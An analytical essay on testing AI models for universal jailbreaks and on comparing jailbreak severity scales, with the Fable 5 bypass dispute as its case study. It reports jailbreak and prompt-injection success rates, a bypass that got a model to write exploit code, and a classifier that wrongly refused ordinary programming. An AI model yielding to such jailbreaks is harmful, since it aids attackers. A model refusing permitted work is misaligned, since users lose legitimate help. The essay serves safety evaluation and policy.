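A lack of published jailbreaks is poor evidence that none exist when finders can't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic both require confidentiality agreements in their bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless the company consents. Other developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

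Developers also decide whether a report counts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate what testers find, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper submits jailbreaks, so both have interests of their own, but the incentive they describe is real. It applies most strongly to borderline cases, such as an attack that gets a model to answer seven questions out of eight.

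Independent trackers avoid some of these problems. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and the company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. The tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, which suggests that a system that stops 1,000 ready-made attacks may not stop a persistent attacker.

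The tracker's results for prompt injection show why every success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. Attackers who had up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, attackers with up to 150 would compromise Argon about 21% of the time.

### A test protocol

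A good protocol can't prove that a system has no universal jailbreaks, but it can tell readers which ones the testers would probably have found. It has six steps:

1. Test the version that customers will use, and measure its false refusals at the same time. A system that refuses everything has no jailbreaks, and the 44% refusal rate of Anthropic's first prototype shows how far a test version can differ from a usable product. The developer has to stop changing the system while testing goes on, which may delay a launch or leave a known weakness open for a few more days.

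2. Fix the attack before choosing the test requests. Red-teamers can develop it on one set of requests, but they should then hand over the finished attack, along with any automatic procedure for inserting new requests, and somebody else should draw the requests that count. Otherwise testers may tailor the attack to each question, as many of Anthropic's participants did by rewording them. In that programme, one question gave way in only four reports and another in more than 30, so the choice of questions could easily decide the result. The price of this step is that it underrates attackers who would keep adapting. Testers should therefore run a separate adaptive test and report its results separately.

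3. Hold out requests, and hold out whole domains as well. If a developer has trained its classifiers on the test requests, a good score may reflect memory. Eight new requests are enough for a first check, but even an attack that succeeds on all eight has demonstrated only about 69% coverage with 95% confidence. Success on all 72 of a larger set would demonstrate about 96%. A held-out domain answers a different question. If red-teamers develop an attack on chemistry requests and it works unchanged on cyber requests they have never seen, it probably exploits something general. All this is expensive because specialists have to write and check the requests, and a request is no longer held out once the developer has seen it.

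Sharma and colleagues did part of this in their automated test, which included 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques kept out of the classifiers' training data, though the attempts still targeted the same ten chemical-weapons questions. In their automated comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. This guards against a classifier scoring well merely because it has learned one person's habits.

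4. Report each domain separately, including the number of attacks tried in it. If a tester spreads 1,000 random attacks evenly over five domains and finds nothing, the upper limit in each domain is about 1.5%, not 0.3%. Getting the lower limit everywhere takes five times as many attacks. A tester who can't afford that should concentrate on the domains where a universal jailbreak would do the most harm, and say that the others had a weaker test.

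5. State the effort, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. That means the number of people and their experience, the hours each of them spent, the attempts, the computing power and the prize money. Readers also need to know what access the testers had, and whether the developer banned accounts as it would in normal use. It helps to run the same search on an older or weaker system, because a team that finds nothing there either has probably tested very little. Keeping these records takes time, and some of the numbers will be rough. A developer may also worry about advertising how much effort an attack takes, although it can publish hours and costs without describing any method.

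6. Retest after every patch, using variants that the developer hasn't seen. OpenAI's success rate of 0% after its changes to Sol was for the attack that had prompted those changes. Likewise, when Anthropic reported that its improved Fable 5 classifier blocked a technique in over 99% of cases, it meant the technique it had trained the classifier to stop. Neither figure establishes that a modified attack would fail.

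Sometimes testers can't even confirm that the original fix worked. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that the attack took six hours to develop and that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking OpenAI's fix.

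Keeping variants back leaves the developer unaware of a working attack while customers are using the system. Testers can limit this risk by retesting within days and then handing over everything they held back. They will need new variants for the next patch, so the problem recurs for as long as the model is on sale. The retest should include harmless requests, because a developer can stop a whole family of attacks by refusing more of what ordinary users ask.

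## How severity ratings treat narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government put it under export controls because of one reported bypass of its safeguards. Anthropic argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify the controls, but the two sides had no agreed scale for rating it. Anthropic and an association of AI developers have since each published a scale, and 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI models, already had its own formula. All three give a jailbreak a more severe rating if it works more widely, but each measures breadth differently.

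### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. It required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to both, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

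Researchers at Amazon had found the bypass. According to Anthropic, the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The administration pointed out that the report came from a trusted partner, and there is another reasonable argument for acting quickly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. Officials who had just learned of a hole in those safeguards could not know whether it allowed worse than the examples in the report. But the order was blunt because it restricted people by nationality rather than by what they asked the model to do.

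Anthropic found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocks as part of its safety margin.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, denied that Amazon's technique was a jailbreak at all. Anthropic blocks this kind of request only as a precaution, as part of a safety margin. The technique is therefore a jailbreak if the term covers anything that gets the model to do what its safeguards block, but not if a jailbreak has to produce help that the provider considers dangerous.

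Anthropic uses the word "jailbreak" for both narrow and universal techniques and separates them by severity. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the clearly harmful requests that a narrow harmful jailbreak or a universal one would unlock. In mid-June the company called Amazon's technique narrow. By 30 June it described every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far as minor.

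The comparison with other models is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If the same prompts also worked on a more obscure flaw that only Fable 5 could find, tests on the reported flaws wouldn't show it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but its published evidence covers only the flaws Amazon reported.

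Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. The company says the reported technique still gets through in fewer than 1% of cases, and that in those cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

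People doing ordinary programming got more false alarms. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, it gave its customers a worse product in order to block something that Haiku 4.5 would have done for them. That may have been worth doing to get the model back on sale, but it is hard to justify as a security measure.

The response to Fable 5 also looks odd given the findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that universal jailbreaks got Sol to help with cyberattacks, whereas the government shut down access to Fable 5 over an "alleged narrow" jailbreak. OpenAI's fixes before launch may justify some difference in treatment, but a system that rated the Fable 5 bypass as more severe than Sol's universal jailbreaks would need a very good explanation.

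### Anthropic's draft: four scores added together

Anthropic published its draft at the start of July. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described it as a scoring model to help companies and governments discuss the risks of bypasses. The draft is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the idea isn't new, and that it is significant because AI laboratories have now reached a conclusion that people who manage software vulnerabilities reached years ago.

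The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. A technique that produces many wrong answers scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.
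- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. If it works on a single vulnerability, it scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

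Anthropic adds the scores and converts the total into a level. But if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, no matter how broad or easy to use it is.

This exception makes sense if the addition stands for a multiplication. Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below. Suppose, as an invented example, that each point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous. Then:

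danger = 3^(capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability)

Two more points for breadth would make a jailbreak nine times as dangerous. A score of 0 multiplies the danger by 1 rather than 0, so without a special rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still reach a high severity level by being broad, easy and public.

The total score sets a minimum severity level. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it if they think the scores understate the risk. For example, they might raise it for a single very dangerous output, a weakness with no foreseeable fix, or a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another unresolved one.

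Based on Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably get 0 for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. That score alone would put it at level 0, regardless of its breadth. It might have scored above 0 for breadth, since Amazon's researchers found several vulnerabilities and only a technique confined to one is certain to get 0. The June argument over whether the bypass was narrow would therefore not have changed the rating, which would have depended on whether other tools could find the same flaws.

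Anthropic measures breadth on this scale by counting the tasks a technique works on, so the result depends on how many tasks the tester tries. A researcher who stops after one working example may submit a universal jailbreak that looks narrow. Raters could avoid this by running every submitted technique on the same set of cyber tasks before scoring its breadth.

### The Forum's framework: capability gain sets the limits

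In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Business Standard's *Explained* describes it as a first version that is open for comment until 21 December and that the Forum plans to test on different jailbreaks.

The framework also rates only cyber jailbreaks, and its four factors closely resemble Anthropic's: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The resemblance is unsurprising, because Anthropic said in June that it was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

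Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that raters grade each factor from 0 to 3 and that the final rating combines severity with likelihood. Presumably, capability gain and scope determine severity, while ease of deployment and discovery determine likelihood. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating. Because of the ceiling, a jailbreak that gives attackers only a small advantage can't get a high rating by being broad, public and easy to use. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain caps the level only if it is 0.

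"Scope" may be harder to grade consistently than Anthropic's "breadth". Business Standard paraphrases it as how "broad or powerful" the unlocked capability is, and a capability can be one without the other. For example, a technique that produces one devastating exploit is powerful but not broad, so raters could agree on every fact about it and still grade its scope differently. The simplest solution would be to count power only under capability gain and use scope for the range of tasks.

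### 0DIN's formula: vendors, models, subjects and detail

The severity scale that 0DIN uses measures something else. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* rates an attack technique across the whole market, from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of the tested vendors, models and subjects on which the technique works. Fidelity is the average quality of the answers, scored from 0 to 1 for detail, correctness and plausibility.

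In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five vendors (0.6), seven of ten models (0.7) and two of three subjects (0.667), with an average fidelity of 80% (0.8):

10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95

Now take a much narrower technique that works on one vendor of five, one model of ten and one subject of three, but gives perfect answers:

10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 4.65

0DIN's five published tests cover methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book, and the subject doesn't affect the score. A technique that gets one model to reproduce the chapter word for word would score 4.65, the same as one that gets it to give complete instructions for a nerve agent.

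0DIN also sets the subject term to 0 if a technique can't be adapted to other kinds of content. This rule would lower the narrow technique's score from 4.65 to 3.65. If a technique has worked on only one of the subjects so far, it isn't obvious which score is right, because the technique may be impossible to adapt or its finder may not have tried hard enough to adapt it.

The weights favour techniques that transfer from one company's models to another's. An extra vendor adds 0.5 points, on top of the points for the extra model. A technique that gets perfect answers on all three subjects from a single model scores only 6.65, although by most of researchers' definitions it is the best candidate for a universal jailbreak. 0DIN's example scores higher, even though it fails on one subject and gives worse answers.

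The subject term is also a poor measure of coverage. Each published test covers one task per subject, so a technique could get full credit for nerve agents by succeeding on that task, even if the model refused every follow-up question. The formula therefore measures breadth across subjects but not breadth within a subject, which matters most for a long project.

These weights are easier to defend as a way to run a bug bounty. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains that 0DIN uses the score to standardise how it sorts and discloses the reports it receives. A technique that works on five companies' models probably reveals a weakness they share, and all five need to know about it. The score is a reasonable guide to how widely a fix is needed, but it doesn't measure well how much harm the jailbreak could do.

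### A narrow catastrophe and a broad nuisance

A good severity scale should put a narrow jailbreak that unlocks catastrophic help above a broad one that unlocks only mild content. The three scales deal with these cases differently:

| Scale | Narrow jailbreak, catastrophic content | Broad jailbreak, mild content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | 4 for capability gain and 0 for breadth; reviewers may raise the level | Level 0 if other tools offer the same help |
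| The Forum's framework | High capability gain sets a floor under the rating | Low capability gain limits the rating |
| 0DIN's formula | 4.65, or 3.65 if the technique can't be adapted | 8.0 for copying the novel on every model |

The 8.0 is for a technique that works on all five vendors and all ten models with perfect fidelity, but on only one of three subjects. So a technique that made every chatbot recite a children's book would score far above one that made a single chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent. If the list contained only that subject and two equally mild ones, and the technique worked on all three, it would score 10.

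In practice, 0DIN's choice of subjects reduces this problem. Four of its five published tests concern lethal drugs or weapons, so any technique that works on at least two of the five must elicit something dangerous. Anyone who used the formula with a different list of subjects could lose that protection. It would be safer to multiply the score by a weight for the most serious subject on which the technique works. With invented weights of 1 for the nerve agent and 0.1 for the novel, the scores would become 4.65 and 0.8.

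Anthropic's draft rates the extreme cases correctly but could go wrong when a broad jailbreak offers a small advantage instead of none. Suppose a narrow jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, because it is secret and very hard to use. A broad, public jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 would score higher with only four points from the other three axes. Reviewers can correct the order by raising the narrow jailbreak's rating, but they can't lower the broad one's, so it stays exaggerated. An exaggerated rating could push a developer into blocking more harmless requests, which is a real concern after the experience with Fable 5's new classifier.

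One reason Anthropic gives for scoring breadth separately is that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a harmful multi-step task. A technique that unlocks only one of 20 steps is nearly worthless, even if that step requires an expert. When a task needs only one answer, breadth adds little to the danger of that answer, although it may let the attacker hit more targets. A fixed number of points for breadth is therefore too low for multi-step tasks and too high for single-answer tasks.

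Raters could instead ask how much of a harmful project the jailbreak makes possible. They would list a few realistic projects, from finding and exploiting one flaw to a full break-in across a company's network, and record which steps of each the jailbreak unlocks. The rating would depend on the most harmful project an attacker could complete. This takes more work than filling in four scores, and someone has to choose the projects. But it would rate a narrow jailbreak as severe when one answer is enough to complete a project, and a universal one as severe when it supplies the long series of answers a project needs.

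According to Business Standard, Microsoft says an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak may produce an offensive poem from a chatbot and a data leak from an agent that can read customer records. This rule is sensible for a company that has just had an incident, but less useful to a developer who learns of a jailbreak before anyone has misused it, because there are no consequences to measure yet.

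### Two scales that cover only cyber

Neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's framework rates jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons, fraud or self-harm. None of 0DIN's five published tests covers cyberattacks. A jailbreak that worked on both anthrax and ransomware would therefore need ratings from two systems whose numbers can't be compared. Working in biology would not raise its rating on either cyber scale. None of 0DIN's published tests covers the subject of Amazon's bypass.

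Cyber is a good place to start because testers can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, whereas no responsible tester can check instructions for a weapon by building it. Testers can also give the same cyber task to other models. Anthropic could check Amazon's findings against a range of models within about two weeks.

Extending the scales to biology would require changing how they score capability. Anthropic's capability score depends partly on whether a jailbreak accelerates experts or helps only novices, and it gives the top score to expert-level help. But the safety case by Clymer and colleagues focuses on novices. A biology jailbreak that raised thousands of beginners to the level of a competent student might deserve a very high rating, even if it taught experts nothing.

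The rule for a capability gain of 0 would also be riskier in biology. Raters in cyber can check fairly directly whether another tool finds the same flaw, but the evidence on uplift in biology is much less certain, so raters there would often be guessing if they gave a 0. A biology version could reserve 0 for cases in which specialists have found equivalent help elsewhere, and start uncertain cases at 1 so that breadth and the other factors still count.

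### Ratings that change with time

The same jailbreak can be critical one year and trivial a few years later. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model into discovering Log4Shell that month, when no other tool can find it, and the rating is severe. In a third, someone does the same today, when every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak drops to level 0.

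Ferreira reports that the baseline for the Forum's framework also changes over time. A changing baseline is the right way to measure what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, but it differs from the CVSS base score, which describes features of a flaw that are meant to stay constant. A jailbreak rating is hard to interpret without knowing its date and which tools the raters used for comparison.

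A moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose five companies have models with the same new hacking ability, and one of them releases its model with weak safeguards. The ability is now widely available, so a jailbreak of any of the other four models gives attackers nothing new and is rated level 0. Each rating is correct, but attackers can do more than before, and no developer has a severe jailbreak to fix. The scale doesn't measure the harm from the careless release because attackers didn't need a jailbreak to use that model.

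For an individual jailbreak, stricter ratings for the other four companies wouldn't help. If attackers can already get the ability, blocking it elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders, who could use it to find and fix flaws. The answer to the wider problem is to assess releases as well as jailbreaks, and to report how far the baseline has moved since the last set of ratings.

Ratings can also become too low. A technique that unlocks only routine work on today's model may unlock something much worse on its successor, if the successor has the same weakness. A developer that rates a jailbreak as informational and doesn't fix it should test it again on each new model.

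0DIN's scores change for a different reason. The company warns that its subjects and groups of models may change as defences improve or deteriorate. 0DIN's earlier post, *Quantifying the Unruly*, capped the number of models at ten, and the current cap is 31. If the cap is the denominator, a technique that works on seven models now gets 7/31 for the model-count term instead of 7/10. The score in 0DIN's example then falls from 6.95 to 6.24, even though the technique is no less dangerous.

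### Who decides the score

Anthropic's June tests had an obvious weakness as evidence in a dispute, because the company ran them while its own product was off the market and then drafted a severity scale on which the bypass would probably rate as informational. That doesn't make the tests wrong, and Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government and with Amazon. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the comparison was fair or was chosen to favor Anthropic.

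Reviewers may raise a level but not lower it, which stops a developer from arguing for a lower level after a high total. The developer can still give low scores in the first place, and a score of 0 for capability gain ends the process at once. A developer that wanted to understate a jailbreak's severity would only have to argue that other tools could do the same, and capability gain is the axis that depends most on tests the developer runs itself. Independent testers should therefore check every 0 for capability gain, at least when the finder disputes it.

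Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped Anthropic with its draft, and the Forum is an association of developers. The companies know their systems best, and a scale they had no part in would probably go unused. They also share an interest in keeping governments from withdrawing their products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate what testers find, and this applies to the design of a scale as well as to individual ratings.

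Other raters have interests too. 0DIN's business depends on a supply of jailbreaks that look worth buying, although its rules screen out easy ones. A technique must work on at least one model other than xAI's Grok, Mistral and Cohere's Command R, which 0DIN considers too willing to break content policies. To qualify for a bounty, the answer must also score at least 70% on the relevant test, or 80% for copyrighted text. A government may be stricter than the evidence warrants because officials will be blamed for an attack but not for a harmless request that a classifier blocked.

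Ratings would be most credible if the finder and the developer scored each jailbreak separately and published both sets of scores, with an outside body settling large differences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could settle these differences in the United States, since it has already tested Fable 5's safeguards. Publishing the individual scores matters more than agreeing on one number. If Amazon had published a score of 2 for its bypass's capability gain and Anthropic had published a 0, readers would have known exactly what the companies disagreed about.

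### Rules for disclosure

When a researcher publishes a confidential jailbreak, its discoverability score on Anthropic's scale rises from 0 to the maximum, even though the model hasn't changed. This reasonably reflects the risk, because more people can use a published attack. But it also gives developers a formal reason to prefer that jailbreaks stay confidential. The score of 0 also assumes that nobody else will find the technique, and an attacker who finds it independently won't tell the raters.

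Software companies usually handle security flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and then the finder may publish. This works less well for jailbreaks because a new classifier may leave the underlying weakness in place, whereas a software patch often removes a flaw completely. Publishing after a fixed period could therefore give attackers a jailbreak that still works.

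The better option is to publish the finding separately from the technique. After a fixed period, a finder could disclose which system the jailbreak affects, the kinds of task it unlocks, its coverage, its scores and whether the fix worked, without releasing the prompts. For the Amazon bypass, such a notice could have included how many vulnerabilities the researchers tried to find, how many Fable 5 identified, and which other models could identify them. Customers and officials need this information to judge the risk, and it would be of little use to an attacker.

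Confidentiality agreements can prevent even that much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside researchers need effective ways to report jailbreaks, and call this a matter of public safety. Anthropic's reporting scheme for Fable 5, on the security platform HackerOne, requires no such agreement but accepts only cyber jailbreaks. The bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks still require one. Neither of the developers' new scales covers these jailbreaks, and outsiders have the least information about them.

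Anthropic has also promised to tell the government quickly about "significant" jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can have those safeguards tested independently. It is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks, it says it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

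These promises would be clearer if they were tied to severity levels. For example, Anthropic could commit to notifying the government within a day of every jailbreak rated high or critical, and to reporting lower-rated ones in a monthly summary. In return, the government could say which levels might lead it to restrict a model. Without such limits, the June suspension may discourage reporting. A researcher who finds a minor bypass has to consider that reporting it could cause all users to lose access to the product, and a company has a new reason to limit outside testing.
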